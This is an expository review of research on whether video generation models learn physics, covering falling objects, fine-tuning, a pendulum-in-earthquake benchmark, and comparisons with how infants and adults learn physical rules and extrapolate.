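*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 pretrained models without fine-tuning them. It used 300 pairs of nearly identical opening frames in which a small difference decides what happens next. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in the first frame, so the cube stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the second, so it falls. The prompt names both outcomes but not the rule that decides between them. Two AI judges watch each generated clip and report what it shows. A model solves a pair only if both judges report the correct outcome for both frames.

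Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, with 31.3% on real scenes (many of them edited photographs) and 5.3% on simulated ones. Scores can fall below chance because a model that always predicts the same outcome solves no pairs. Among the pairs with clearly visible outcomes, the models showed the same future for both frames in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones.

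The remaining pairs show that the models made little use of the deciding detail in simulation. Across all 11 models, the two frames had clearly different outcomes in 362 real pairs, and 307 of these were correct. Only 60 of the 102 such simulated pairs were correct, not much better than chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain familiar cues, such as a ring that is obviously wider than its post.

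With one clip per frame, the test could miss a small shift in a model's probabilities. To check for such a shift, the researchers moved objects across the boundary in 30 small steps and pooled the results over 16 scenes. For the three video models they tested, the share of clips showing the event differed by at most 6 percentage points between the two sides of the boundary.

The deciding detail was visible, unlike in the ball scenes, where a single pixel determined the outcome. A coding agent that measured the image with its own programs solved 93.3% of the real pairs. The models could also draw most of the outcomes. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solved 73.7% of all pairs when the prompt stated what would happen, so its main difficulty was working out from the opening frame which outcome to draw.

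### Slow falls

Pretrained models also make things fall too slowly. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a picture of a ball above the ground and timed its fall in the resulting videos. A ball that falls a height h in time t has an effective gravity of 2h/t². The models' average effective gravity ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. A 5-billion-parameter version of Wan averaged 1.81, at which a one-metre drop takes 1.05 seconds instead of 0.45.

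The clips could be in slow motion, since nothing in a generated video fixes the length of a second. Thozhiyoor and colleagues therefore sped up each model's clips by a constant factor. This brought the averages close to 9.81 m/s², but individual falls still ranged from 1.76 to 49.15 m/s² for the same version of Wan.

Clip length also seems to matter. In *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gravity appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in 3-second clips than in 8-second ones. If a model stretched the same fall to fill each clip, the factor would be (8/3)², or about 7.1.

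### Learning to drop things

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025; not the Li and colleagues who built LDR) tried to correct such errors by fine-tuning Open-Sora, a publicly available video generator. They trained it on 5,000 simulated two-second clips of household objects falling onto the ground or onto other objects. The objects start 0.5 to 1.5 metres up and 1 to 3 metres from the camera.

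The model receives one image of an object in mid-air and generates a video of the fall. To make the test realistic, volunteers hung objects from thin wires and filmed 361 drops in kitchens, offices, parks and other places.

After this first stage, Li and colleagues added a second in which the model generates whole clips from noise. Another network measures a feature of each clip, and training adjusts the generator to bring that measurement closer to that of the simulated original. They tried three features separately: the object's outline, the apparent motion between frames, and the distance of each part of the scene from the camera. Each score compares the generated clip with the simulated one and includes no formula for gravity.

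| Model | Position error, real drops | Position error, simulated drops | Overlap, simulated drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora before fine-tuning | 0.175 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| CogVideoX, the best other pretrained model on position | 0.138 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Open-Sora after 5,000 clips | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| With outline reward added | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| With motion reward added | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
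| With distance reward added | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

(The simulated drops use objects and backgrounds that were not in training. Overlap compares the object's outline with the correct one, and higher is better.)

Fine-tuning on only simulated drops reduced the position error on real drops by more than half. Much of this gain came from making objects fall at all, because in many of the pretrained models' clips the object just hung in the air. The rewards brought smaller gains. Rewarding motion or distance improved the object's path but reduced the overlap between its outline and the real object's, and some objects became blurry.

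Li and colleagues also trained the same generating network from random starting weights, keeping the pretrained compressor. With the same 5,000 clips, it did worse than the pretrained version. Pretraining helped, but it may have supplied general skill at drawing and following objects rather than any knowledge of gravity.

Others think the models already gain this knowledge in pretraining. *PhysAlign* (2026), which fine-tuned a generator on 3,000 synthetic videos, attributes its success to what pretrained video models already encode about motion. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* offers some support, since it found signs of physical plausibility inside its models even when the generated clip broke the relevant law.

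Thozhiyoor and colleagues reach a similar view from an even smaller training set. They trained a small add-on to Wan with 100 clips of single falling balls, which raised its effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43. Their shortened version of the PISA recipe reached 4.07 on the same clips. The add-on also helped when two balls fell from different heights, a good case of combinatorial generalisation because it had never seen this in training. Both balls should take the same time to fall the lower ball's distance. The higher ball was about four frames too quick on average before training and about one frame too quick afterwards. But effective gravity in individual clips still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64, so the model had not learned one consistent value.

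### Falls from greater heights and distances

Li and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on objects dropped from heights of up to 2.5 metres and distances of up to 5 metres. The average error in fall time was 0.091 seconds inside the training ranges and 0.187 seconds outside them. The position error rose less, from 0.036 to 0.044, but distant objects move across less of the picture as they fall, which keeps this error small.

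The timing error is large for such short falls, even inside the training ranges. Drops from 0.5 to 1.5 metres take between 0.32 and 0.55 seconds. If the test heights were spread evenly, a model that made every object fall for 0.45 seconds would be off by only about 0.06 seconds on average. Some of the measured error may come from how impact is detected, which is by finding the first frame in which the object moves upward. Either way, the timing results are weak evidence that the model learned to work out fall time from height, even for drops within the training ranges.

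A larger and more varied training set did not remove the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Open-Sora on 50,000 simulated falls, throws and slides down or up ramps. The fine-tuned model's acceleration error was 3.32 within the ranges used in training and 6.15 in tests with greater heights, faster throws, different slopes or altered friction.

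They then added a reward for constant acceleration. If φ(t) is the apparent motion from one frame to the next, the reward pushes the model towards

φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1) = 0

LDR's formula builds the same assumption into the model as a fixed step, whereas here the assumption only guides training. This reward and a second one reduced the errors to 3.04 and 5.16, but most of the gap remained. The second reward compares the clip's visual features with those of the simulated original. Without it, the model learned to make objects vanish, because a scene with no motion has perfectly constant acceleration.

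### Why one picture allows many fall times

A single picture doesn't show how large or how far away an object is. Imagine a camera at floor level and a ball half a metre up, 2 metres away. A ball twice as wide, one metre up and 4 metres away, looks exactly the same. The first takes 0.32 seconds to land and the second takes 0.45. Li and colleagues write the object's height in the picture as

y(t) = (f/Z)(Y₀ − ½gt²)

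where f is the camera's focal length, Z the distance to the object, Y₀ its starting height and g the strength of gravity. The opening picture fixes only the ratio Y₀/Z, so the correct prediction is a distribution of fall times.

This lets researchers test whether a generator produces each possible outcome as often as it should, which the ball experiments did not do. Li and colleagues made another 5,000 clips from 1,000 opening scenes. They moved each object to a random distance between 2 and 18 metres and resized it so that the opening picture stayed the same. They turned off shadows, which would have revealed the distance.

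The correct probability of a fall time t is proportional to t, between the shortest and longest possible times. Longer falls are more common because fall time grows only with the square root of height. In the floor-level example, the ball could be anywhere from half a metre up and 2 metres away to 4.5 metres up and 18 metres away, so the fall could take 0.32 to 0.96 seconds. The midpoint, 0.64 seconds, corresponds to a height of 2 metres and a distance of 8 metres. Only 6 of the 16 metres of possible distance are closer than that, so 37.5% of falls should take less than 0.64 seconds and 62.5% should take more.

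Li and colleagues trained the model on these clips and generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. Each individual path they examined matched a real fall, given the distance implied by its fall time. But the distribution of fall times was wrong for all 50 pictures, according to a standard statistical test.

The result does not show how wrong the spread was. With this many samples, the test detects a gap of about 13 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. In the floor-level example, detecting every impact one frame late would produce a gap of about 14. A small but consistent timing error could therefore cause a failure by itself. Later work on other models is consistent with PISA's result, though. *CaliBench* (2026) tested six video models on nine setups governed by chance and found that the models gave too much probability to a few outcomes.

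### A lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* studies a more complex motion, that of a lamp hanging from a ceiling as an earthquake shakes it. A model has to generate 12 seconds of the lamp's movement from the first frame, the ceiling's movement as a list of numbers, and a video of the ceiling with the lamp hidden.

The researchers adapted six pretrained models: Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA. Three of them had also been tested on the Flip Test, where they solved 7% to 14% of the pairs. The training set had 5,206 simulated videos with eight lamp shapes and five pendulum lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. The researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only small additions to each network. As with the ball models, the training error had no term for any physical law.

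Before this training, no model produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. Afterwards, Wan's horizontal error on 400 unseen cases averaged 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of a pixel. Wan also responded correctly in 60 of 63 tests where the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through, so it was not just replaying training videos.

#### Three rules that almost work

A model can learn the wrong rule and still make only small errors, because most swings in the training videos are small and a simplified pendulum describes small swings very well. The researchers therefore tested three effects, each of which would be missing if the model had learned a simpler rule.

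| Effect | Simpler rule without it | Size in training | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | The lamp moves with the ceiling | – | 6 |
| Arc of the rod | The lamp moves only sideways | 5.8% | 5 |
| Longer period for larger swings | Every swing takes equally long | 0.74% | 5 |

(Sizes are squared displacements, as a share of the swing's own. The dash marks the swing itself.)

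A pendulum responds strongly when shaken at its natural frequency, which is called resonance. A lamp hanging from a ceiling moves along with the ceiling when the shaking is slow, swings widely when it is near the lamp's natural frequency, and hardly moves when it is fast. All six models showed this pattern, and their response at resonance was within 6% of the correct one.

The second effect comes from the rigid rod, which keeps the lamp on a circle. If the rod has length D and the lamp has moved sideways by x, the lamp rises by

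z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/2D

A lamp on a one-metre rod rises about 4.6 centimetres, or a little more than two pixels, when it swings 30 centimetres to either side. SANA was the only model to fail this test, because its lamps strayed too far from the circle on larger swings.

The third effect is that larger swings take longer. If T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians, then

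T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

A one-metre pendulum has a T₀ of 2.01 seconds. At 60°, θ is 1.047 and θ²/16 is 0.069, so the formula gives a period of about 2.14 seconds. The exact period is 2.15 seconds; the difference comes from smaller terms that the formula leaves out. If the swing stayed this large for 12 seconds, the lamp would be about four tenths of a swing behind one with a period of T₀.

To measure this, the researchers released lamps from different angles under a still ceiling and compared each period with the period at 10°. The period at 60° should be 7.1% longer than at 10°. A score of 1 means the model reproduced the full increase, and 0 means its period did not depend on the angle. A model passed if its median score was above 0.5. When the models were first given two seconds of a true swing, five passed, with medians from 0.60 to 1.32. The passing models therefore include one that produced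 only 60% of the effect and one that overshot it by about a third.

Two seconds is about one full swing, so the models might have copied the period they had just seen. The researchers checked this by showing the models a false swing that ended in the same position but had the period of a small swing. Copying would have brought the score close to 0, but the score fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

The 0.74% figure understates the effect because it compares squared displacements. Its square root is about 9%, so the correction was roughly a tenth as large as the swing. However, the correction came mostly from the 1.0% of two-second training windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°, or about 300 windows if each video supplied six.

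The collision models had trouble when a rare rule looked the same as a common one. The pendulum models had an easier task, because the angle shows how large a swing is and one equation covers both large and small swings.

### Releasing the lamp from 60°

The results changed when the models saw only one frame of a lamp held at 45° or 60°. Wan was the only model that still reproduced the longer period, and it did so in three of four sets of runs with different starting noise. In each set, 11 to 18 of its 20 releases had a period closer to the true one than to that of a simple pendulum. No other model had more than 4 such releases. The lamps generated by Hunyuan and Helios did not swing in any of the 40 releases from 60°. Other models shrank the swing, kept its period constant or shortened the period.

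Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos and Kandinsky needed the two seconds of history to reproduce the effect, and SANA failed at 60° even with it. Without the history, a model has to infer that the lamp starts at rest. The researchers conclude that a model can have learned a law and still generate the wrong motion because it misjudged the starting state.

That explanation fits Hunyuan, whose lamp started swinging once the model was given a history ending in the same position. The training videos also suggest why a single frame was hard. They all begin with the lamp at rest in its normal hanging position, so the models had never had to start a swing from a raised lamp. Yet they could do this at 10° and 20°, where all six models made the lamp swing in at least 78 of 80 releases. They had therefore not simply learned to leave the lamp in place until the ceiling moved. Their difficulty grew as the pose became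 less familiar.

#### Which parts are extrapolation

The release from 60° is not a clean test of extrapolation to larger swings, because some training windows contained swings beyond 45° and may have included swings of 60°. The paper does not give the largest angle. The lamp is also briefly at rest and far to one side at the end of any large swing. The test was new in using this position as the only opening frame, with a still ceiling. For swings of 45°, the test is closer to combinatorial generalisation.

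Pendulum length provides a clearer test, because the researchers know the training range exactly. They tested lamps with lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated which length best fit each generated motion. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. Its lamps therefore did not revert to the nearest training length, whereas the ball models trained from scratch had shifted new speeds towards those seen in training. The models also received the length as a number, but they seem to have taken it from the picture, because the motion still matched the lamp's visible length when the researchers supplied a wrong number.

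### Passing the motion on

A model with the correct law and starting state can still get a long video wrong. The models generate two seconds at a time, and each new window starts from the last two seconds of output, so the lamp's position and velocity can carry over only through those frames.

To measure how much error builds up in this way, the researchers replaced the generated history with true frames before each new window. This removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. In another test, they repeated the last true frame throughout the history, which kept the lamp's position but removed its motion. Errors grew about tenfold, so the models used the motion in the history and not just the last frame.

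The windows can change the apparent physics. When the researchers kept fewer new frames from each window and restarted more often, Wan's swings died down up to twice as fast, although their period still grew with the angle.

Brief events were harder to learn. The researchers trained a version of Wan on two further systems, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on its base and strikes the floor. The block should suddenly lose some of its speed at each impact. In the generated videos, it lost only 31% of the speed it should have lost, and the figure stayed below half even when the model was given the true history. The longer period of a large swing affects the motion at every moment, but an impact lasts only a frame or two, so it may give the network much less to learn from.

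### The same lamps without pretraining

To see what pretraining contributed, the researchers trained two smaller networks on the same lamp videos from random starting weights. One was a small version of Wan, and the other predicted the compressed video directly, without removing noise. Both used Wan's pretrained compressor.

On ordinary test cases, these networks had only about half the error of the pretrained Wan, so an in-distribution test would have ranked them above it. Both also reproduced the longer period when given two seconds of history, so they could learn this effect from the lamp videos alone.

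Both networks did much worse on unfamiliar scenes. From a single frame at 45° or 60°, neither could preserve the lamp's shape. At pendulum lengths outside the training range, their motion extended beyond that range in the right direction in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When three lamps hung from the ceiling, both networks merged them into one lamp in the middle, where the lamp hung in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate, and Wan could also make a lamp in a real photograph swing with roughly the right period.

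Pretraining could plausibly explain this difference, but so could model size. The small version of Wan had as many trainable parameters as were added to the pretrained version, but the pretrained version also used a much larger frozen network. Training a full-size Wan from random weights would separate the two explanations. PISA made that kind of comparison with Open-Sora, but did not report how the version without pretraining handled unfamiliar heights and distances.

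## Children's partial rules and video models of block towers

Like a pretrained video model, a child starts a physics test with experience of ordinary scenes. That experience usually fits more than one rule, and for months or years children follow rules that work in common cases and fail elsewhere. Developmental psychologists have worked out the order in which children learn some of these partial rules. In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) tested whether a video model learns in the same order and found that it doesn't.

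### Will the box stay up?

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant watches a possible event and an impossible one, and looking longer at one suggests that the infant didn't expect it. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy* (Baillargeon, 2002) summarises a decade of such work, including experiments in which a hand releases a box on or near a platform. The table shows what infants seem to expect at each age. A real box would fall in all four cases.

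| Where the hand releases the box | 3 months | 5 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In mid-air | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Against the side of the platform | Stays | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| On top, with a small overlap | Stays | Stays | Falls | Falls |
| On top, with much of its base supported but its larger end hanging off | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls |

At three months, infants expect a box to stay up if it has any contact with the platform. They take into account the type of contact at about five months, the amount of overlap at six and a half months, and the shape of the box at a year. This sequence is simplified. For instance, preliminary data suggested that infants who have just learned about overlap expect a box to stay up with 66% of its base supported but not with 50%, although half is usually enough. Hespos and Baillargeon (2007) tested the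 steps at five and a half and six and a half months using infants' actions, and the results agreed with those from looking times.

Most of these experiments show only that infants are not surprised when a badly supported box stays up. They may expect it to stay up, or they may have no expectation at all. Experiments with screens provide better evidence of false expectations. Baillargeon and a colleague showed infants aged two and a half months a cylinder passing behind a screen that had a large gap in the middle and a strip joining its two halves at the top. An adult expects to see the cylinder in the gap. The infants looked longer when it appeared there than when it appeared between two separate screens. When the cylinder never appeared, they looked longer with the separate screens. They seem to have followed the rule that anything behind a screen is hidden, and to have counted the joined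 halves as one screen.

### Rules or remembered scenes

Some psychologists have explained infants' expectations much as Kang and colleagues explained the ball models' errors. In 1997 Bogartz and colleagues proposed that infants store "videotapes" of events, retrieve the most relevant one, and attend to a new event when it doesn't match. Baillargeon replies that this proposal can't explain why infants are surprised by possible events, since there should be no mismatch to detect.

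The reply is weaker than it looks, because a learner that imitates similar cases will have false expectations whenever the most similar case is the wrong one. If the closest stored scene is of a toy passing behind an ordinary screen, then a cylinder that appears in the middle of a joined screen does not match it.

Infants' reasoning also looks partly case-based by the test that Hu and colleagues used for language models, because their knowledge depends on experience with closely related events. At about three and a half months, infants take an object's height into account when it goes behind a screen. They don't do this for an object lowered into a container until seven and a half months, or for an object under a cover until about twelve months. In one comparison, infants aged four and a half months saw a short container completely hide a tall object. They noticed the problem when the object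 was lowered behind the container but not when it was lowered inside. These results do not show that infants retrieve particular memories, but what they first learn about height is much narrower than the physical rule.

### An item that separates the rules

Older children can answer questions, so psychologists can test them with more precisely chosen cases. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler developed a way to find out which rule a child uses to predict how a balance scale will move. The scale has equally spaced pegs along each arm, and a pin holds it still while the child looks at the weights. The correct rule is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down.

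*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes the four rules Siegler proposed. Under Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the numbers are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both number and distance, and guesses when they conflict. Under Rule IV, the child compares torques.

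Suppose a balance scale has three weights at distance 2 on the left and two weights at distance 4 on the right. A child who thinks the side with more weight goes down will predict that the scale tips to the left. The torques are 6 on the left and 8 on the right, so it tips to the right.

This is the same method as the conflict tests on coloured balls and squares, and it has the same limitation, which is that a case separates only the rules someone thought to compare. Later researchers found that some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. For the item above, the sums are 5 and 6, so these children also choose the right-hand side and seem to understand torque. Jansen and colleagues report that adding and similar shortcuts are among the most common strategies from the age of 11. It takes another item to expose them:

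| Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Adding | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at distance 2 | 2 at distance 2 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 at distance 2 | 2 at distance 4 | Balance | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 at distance 2 | 2 at distance 4 | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| 3 at distance 2 | 1 at distance 5 | Left | Left | Right | Left |

Every child would get full marks on a test made up only of items like the first. Across all four items, each rule produces a different set of answers.

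The answers a test allows can also hide errors. Siegler's method offers three: left down, right down or balance. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked 40 children about each arm separately. Nine of the twenty children aged 4 to 5 gave impossible answers, mostly that both arms would go down or that one would go down while the other stayed still. None of those aged 9 to 10 did. Some of the younger children apparently did not understand that the beam is a single rigid piece. Siegler's three answers could not have revealed this, because all of them fit a rigid beam. The coin experiment with V-JEPA 2 had a similar weakness, since its scoring allowed only "coin" or "empty".

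### Following a rule without containing one

A child whose answers fit Rule I may not be applying an explicit rule. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, studied a very small network that has no stored rules, only connections that change a little with each training example. As training continues, its answers first fit Rule I and later fit Rule II.

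The network learns to use weight first because of the mix of items it was trained on. The designers took all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one to five distances, then added nine extra copies of every item with equal distances. Of the resulting 1,750 items, 1,250 had equal distances, so counting weights gave the right answer at least 71% of the time. Schapiro and McClelland note that this may not be why children favour weight. Distance may be harder to take in because it depends on the position of both the weights and the centre.

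They also argue that children change more gradually than Siegler's rules imply. In data from about 300 children, some scored in line with Rule I on a first test and did better on a second. Of these, 57% had a second score between those expected for Rule I and Rule II. Jansen and colleagues interpret the same change as sudden, and the dispute continues.

The training that helps a child move to the next rule depends on which rule the child already uses. In an experiment with 420 children, Jansen and colleagues tried drawing attention to the neglected information and giving feedback when children were wrong. Both led children using Rule I to change their approach, and the change lasted at least two weeks. Only feedback led children using Rule II to change, and its effect didn't last.

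### A video model of two blocks

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used Baillargeon's sequence to test two ideas about development. One is that children's knowledge improves through gradual optimisation, by many small corrections, as a neural network's does in training. The other is that their knowledge becomes more complex with age.

Their model is a recurrent state space model, an older and much smaller type of video generator than the diffusion models in the other experiments. It keeps a running summary of the clip, the latent state, and uses it to predict the next frame. Training reduces the sum over all frames of

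−log p(o_t | s_t) + β · KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

Here o_t is the frame at time t and s_t is the latent state. The first term is large when the model gives the true frame a low probability. In the second term, p_t and q_t are the model's estimates of the state before and after it receives the new frame, and KL measures how far apart they are. The weight β sets how heavily training penalises that difference. With a high β, the latent state can hold less information about each frame, so the model has to use a simpler description.

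The researchers studied gradual optimisation by setting β to 1 and testing the model after each of 180 passes through the training data. They studied growing complexity by comparing fully trained models with β values ranging from 8 down to 1.

The training data were 100,000 clips from the Unity game engine, each with 20 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The clips show two coloured blocks in a grey room, one released on or near the other, with random sizes, colours, positions and camera angles. The upper block is a cube in half of the clips and L-shaped in the rest. Two more datasets of the same size show objects passing behind screens and objects rolling down a slope into other objects.

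For each of Baillargeon's four steps, the researchers made 80 pairs of test clips with the same first frame. In the overlap pairs, the upper block barely rests on the lower one. It falls in the possible clip and stays up in the impossible one. The model's surprise at a frame is −log p(o_t | s_t), which here amounts to the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. The model passes a pair if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip in most frames.

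By the end of training, the model passed most of the pairs for three of the four steps. But it improved on all the steps at about the same rate, whereas infants take more than nine months to get from the first to the last. Its second-best result was on shape, the step that infants reach last. Changing β made little difference, and the model did about as well with β at 8 as at 1. Neither idea of development reproduced the infants' order.

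The results were the same on the other two datasets. Infants learn about three kinds of screen one after another between the ages of two and a half and three and a half months, while the model learned about all three at about the same time.

With collisions, infants go through stages of having wrong expectations. At first they expect a struck object to move equally far whatever the size of the object that hits it. At around eight months, they also come to expect that tall objects will not move at all when hit. A learner in either stage should be more surprised by the possible clip than by the impossible one, so its score should drop below half, but the model's score never did. This result is stronger than the one for blocks, because a learner with a partial rule should make wrong predictions, rather than just progress slowly toward the full rule. For example, a three-month-old who relies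 on contact should be surprised when a barely supported box falls.

### The same blocks, the opposite conclusion

A year earlier, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, the same three researchers (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2022) had concluded that this type of model does follow the infants' order. Here too they trained it on 100,000 clips of two blocks. They measured the gap in surprise between the impossible and the possible clip after each pass through the data, and fitted a straight line to the gap's growth. The slopes were 0.390 for contact, 0.261 for type of contact, 0.170 for overlap and 0.059 for shape, which matches the order in which infants learn.

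A steeper slope doesn't mean that the model learned the rule earlier, though. If it learns two rules at the same moment, and the gap in surprise then settles at 40 units for one and 10 for the other, the first slope will be four times as steep. The gap probably depends a good deal on how different the two clips look, and a block that hangs in mid-air differs more from one that falls than a block that stays in place differs from one that tips over.

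The share of pairs passed is a better measure of when a model learns something, because each pair counts once no matter how large the gap is. The earlier paper also calculated surprise differently, using the KL term, but the 2023 paper tested that measure too and found only slight differences. The change in conclusion therefore seems to come mostly from the scoring, and the later result is more reliable.

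### What the infants had seen

Even so, the mismatch is weak evidence about whether children learn by gradual optimisation, because the model's training data differed so much from the infants' experience. The training clips included every kind of support from the first pass, in random order, and half of them had an L-shaped block on top. An infant mostly sees plates and cups that someone has placed stably.

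Baillargeon thinks that experience partly determines when infants learn each rule. On her account, infants look for a new rule when they notice outcomes that their present rule can't predict. Things rarely fall when adults put them on tables, so infants have little reason to think about how far an object overlaps its support until they can sit up and put things down themselves, at about six months. If she is right, we shouldn't expect a learner that sees all the cases at once to learn the rules in the same order as infants, even if it learns in the same way.

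The expectation that tall objects don't move may also come from experience. Most of the tall things a baby bumps into are walls and furniture, which don't move. This expectation is an unintended rule, much like the link between red and slow in the spring videos. The model had no basis for learning it from the collision clips, since tall objects in them moved when hit. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also make this point.

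The experiment is evidence against a simpler idea, that some physical rules are so much easier to learn than others that any network trained on video will learn them in the same order as infants. This conclusion holds for only one kind of model. In 2019, Marcel Binz and Dominik Endres reported that networks did follow the infants' order for both support and screens, but they used simpler networks, two-dimensional scenes and labels that gave the right answer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues do not know which of these differences matters, and they suggest trying other models, including diffusion models.

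Infants also seem to need far fewer examples than the video model, which went through its 99,000 training clips 180 times. In one of Baillargeon's experiments, 11-month-olds watched six events with three lopsided boxes, each of which stayed up when its larger end was on the platform and fell when its smaller end was. They then looked longer at a new L-shaped box that stayed up with its larger end unsupported, about six weeks earlier than infants usually do. Other infants, who saw the boxes behave the opposite way, did not learn the reverse rule, perhaps because they could make no sense of it given what they knew about weight, or because they had already seen too many lopsided things fall. Either way, the infants were adding to eleven months of experience, while the video model started with none.

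A fairer comparison would train the model on something closer to an infant's experience. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest SAYCam, a collection of videos recorded from infants' point of view, with records of when each child saw each scene. An easier test would keep the simulated blocks but change the order in which the model sees them, starting with well-supported blocks and adding small overlaps and L-shaped blocks later. If the model then learned the rules in the same order as infants, the timing of experience could explain that order without any special way of learning.

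## How adults extrapolate a partly learned rule of motion

Kang and colleagues compare their ball models with adults, writing that a person who has learned a physical law "can easily extrapolate" to situations never observed before. They offer no evidence for this. In the experiments they describe, people only rated generated clips and did not have to predict where a ball would go.

The statement is partly true by definition, because we would hardly say that someone had learned the law of inertia if they couldn't apply it to a slow ball. But the ball models saw only examples from a limited range and were never given the law, so a fair comparison needs people who have also seen only examples. The same paper acknowledges that people also find it hard to derive precise laws from data, since scientists took centuries to arrive at Newton's.

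### Learning a relation from its middle

Psychologists study this kind of learning with numerical relations and call it function learning. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) taught 108 students how an imaginary substance affects arousal. On each trial, a student saw a bar showing the amount of the substance, set a second bar to the expected level of arousal, and then saw the correct level. The amounts could run from 0 to 100, but training used only those from 30 to 70. After 200 trials, the students made 45 predictions without feedback: 15 for amounts below the training range, 15 within it and 15 above it.

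One group of students learned a linear rule, in which x is the amount and y the arousal:

y = 2.2x + 30

The other two groups learned curved rules, one exponential and one quadratic. On new amounts inside the training range, all three groups did well, with an average error of 3.2 on a scale of 250. Outside that range, their answers went far beyond any they had given in training and followed the general shape of the rule, but with consistent errors. On average, the answers were too low at both ends of the linear rule and too high at both ends of each curved rule.

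A learner that copies the nearest example cannot produce this pattern. Suppose a learner has seen the linear rule at amounts of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and must then predict arousal at 10 and 90.

| Way of predicting | Amount of 10 | Amount of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 52 | 228 |
| Copy the nearest example | 96 | 184 |
| Give the average training answer | 140 | 140 |
| Extend a straight line from the last two examples | 52 | 228 |
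| The same, with the outermost examples remembered 4 too low | 40 | 216 |

The copying learner answers 184 for 90, as it would for any amount above 70, because 70 is still the nearest example. Its graph is flat on both sides of the training range. DeLosh and colleagues also tested a more flexible associative model, which blends the answers to many similar examples. Even when they made its similarity measure broad enough to cover the whole scale, its answers went only slightly beyond the trained ones.

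The last row of the table shows how people might come to be too low at both ends. It follows the model that fitted the students best, which DeLosh and colleagues call the extrapolation-association model, or EXAM. EXAM stores examples, finds the one closest to the new amount, and adjusts its answer by the local slope:

prediction = Yᵢ + slope × (x − Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the closest trained amount and Yᵢ is the answer learned for it. At the edge of the training range, the slope comes from the two outermost examples. If the model has learned 180 instead of 184 for an amount of 70, the slope between 60 and 70 falls from 2.2 to 1.8, and the prediction for 90 is 180 + 1.8 × 20 = 216, which is too low. At the other end, learning 92 instead of 96 for an amount of 30 makes the line steeper, so the prediction for 10 is also too low. Feedback on neighbouring examples helps EXAM learn, so it tends to learn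 the outermost examples less well because they have neighbours on only one side. Its answers start at zero, so a poorly learned answer is too low.

This explanation only partly works. EXAM fitted the students less well at the low end of the linear rule, and when DeLosh and colleagues gave it the same settings for all three rules, it extended the linear one perfectly, which the students did not. The response scale may also have contributed to the students' errors, because the correct answer for an amount of 100 is 250, the highest the bar could show, so any wrong answer there had to be too low. But that limit does not apply at the low end, where the students' predictions were also too low. The errors there also rule out a simple pull towards the average training answer, which would have made the predictions too high.

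The curved rules give clearer evidence of straight-line extrapolation. The quadratic rule was

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

The curve rises from 177 at an amount of 30 to 210 at 50, returns to 177 at 70, and drops almost to zero at both ends of the scale. Its slope at 30 is 3.33, so a straight line continued from there would reach about 77 at 0. The students who extrapolated at both ends gave average answers of 63 and 81 at the two extremes, much closer to the straight line than to the curve. They had learned the curve's direction but underestimated how much it would steepen.

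Training on 20 or 50 different amounts instead of 8 made no reliable difference to the students' extrapolation. Likewise, more videos from the same range did not reliably help the ball models outside it. In a second experiment that also bears on the ball models, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 new students only to learn individual pairs of plant hormone and plant height, without mentioning any relation between them. These students extrapolated in nearly the same way, so people don't need to be told to look for a rule to extrapolate this way.

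Students differed widely in ways the averages do not show. Of the 36 who learned the quadratic rule, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end, and two at neither. Those two gave flat answers close to the ones they had learned in training, as a learner that copies examples would. Scores inside the training range did not reveal these differences, just as they did not distinguish the arrow-drawing models that Sethi and colleagues trained with different random seeds.

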